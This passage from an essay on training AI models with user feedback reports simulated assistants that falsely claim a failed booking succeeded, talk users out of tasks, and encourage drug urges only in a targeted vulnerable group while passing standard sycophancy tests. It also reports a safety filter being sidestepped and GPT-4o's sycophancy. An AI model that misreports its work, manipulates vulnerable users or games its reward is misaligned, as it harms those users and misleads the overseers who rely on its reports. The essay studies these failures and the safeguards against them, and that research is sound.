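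In one scenario, a user asked the assistant to book a flight or something similar, and the booking system returned an error that only the assistant could see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the assistant mentioned the error. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip. Both responses avoid rejection. Talking users out of the trip also removes the task the assistant could fail at, which resembles Composer's unnecessary questions.

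In another scenario, users told the assistant about harmful urges, such as a temptation to take drugs. Most simulated users rated sensible advice highly, but 2% gave high ratings when the assistant encouraged the urge. The model learned to recognise that 2% from details in their background and encouraged only them. A model that encouraged everyone would have lost reward from the other 98%, so training favoured one that could tell the groups apart. Williams and colleagues had described the 2% as gullible or dependent on the assistant, but the targeting also appeared without such an obvious clue.

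The harm is hard to find when the model targets only certain users. In the version where 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

Two safeguards had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data, even when they made up as much as 75% of it, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the drug scenario but made the model look better on the standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking scenario the assistant switched from lying to steering people away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

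These results show what training can produce if some people reward harmful behaviour, but they don't measure how many people do. The simulated users were crude, and the researchers call one scenario's setup unrealistic. The models were also small by current standards, with at most 27 billion parameters.

Later evidence from real users supports parts of the argument. Composer learned to avoid penalties in live use, and the GPT-4o update showed that a model that pleases people can pass an A/B test. In Meta's live test, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people may be especially open to influence. But none of these cases included a test of whether the model treated vulnerable people differently, so the most alarming result from 2024 has still been shown only in simulation. A company could test it with real users by comparing a model's advice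 before and after training on feedback, separately for groups of users with different histories.

### The case for using rejections anyway

The strongest reason to use people's rejections is that they reveal things other methods miss. Hong and colleagues asked 26 general-purpose language models to distinguish 1,000 answers that users had rated well from 1,000 that they had rated badly. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 89% of the good answers but only 62% of the bad ones. DeepSeek V3 recognised 12% of the bad ones. Excessive length was the most common fault in the bad answers, and a model may miss it if it checks mainly for factual errors.

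The researchers then trained a reward model on about 17,000 answers that people had explicitly liked or disliked. It recognised 72% of the bad answers and 82% of the good ones. Its overall accuracy was 77%, only slightly higher than Claude's 75%, so its main advantage was in detecting dissatisfaction. A model can therefore learn to predict explicit dislikes, though some of those dislikes may be reactions to unwelcome truths.

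Real use also includes situations that developers wouldn't think to simulate. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate realistically than the programmer. They argue that live training makes cheating harder to get away with, because real people notice when the work isn't done, and each attempt becomes a kind of bug report. This works well for code that fails to run but badly for a false booking confirmation or bad advice, because the person may be pleased at the time and discover the problem weeks later.

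Meta's experiment suggests that the feedback should have limited influence. Han and colleagues combined the reward for hearts with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. With a weight of 0.1 on hearts, people left 9.7% more hearts in a live test, while the model's helpfulness score fell by 4%. With a weight of 0.3, hearts rose by 28% and the helpfulness score fell by 16%. They suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer is already very helpful, so that charm can't make up for a poor answer. This resembles the gate that Li and Gao proposed for X.

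Companies can also use feedback to check models without training on it. Across ten versions of Meta's assistant that the company hadn't trained to earn hearts, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of messages that received hearts. A company could use such a score to predict whether people will like a new version less. The score becomes less reliable once a company trains a model on it, and it would not have dropped for the GPT-4o update if people liked the flattery.

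OpenAI's remedies rely more on human judgement. After the update, it promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, give more weight to expert testers, and block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. These measures address the failure it described, but they depend on the company being willing to hold back a release despite favourable metrics.

An assistant can get much of the value of a rejection without any change to the model that all users share. If someone says a pasta recipe should be vegan, the assistant can revise it immediately and remember this for next time, without inferring anything about other people. Remembering a diet carries little risk, but an assistant that remembers someone dislikes being contradicted could become sycophantic toward that person, as GPT-4o did with users more widely, and tests of the shared model might never detect it.
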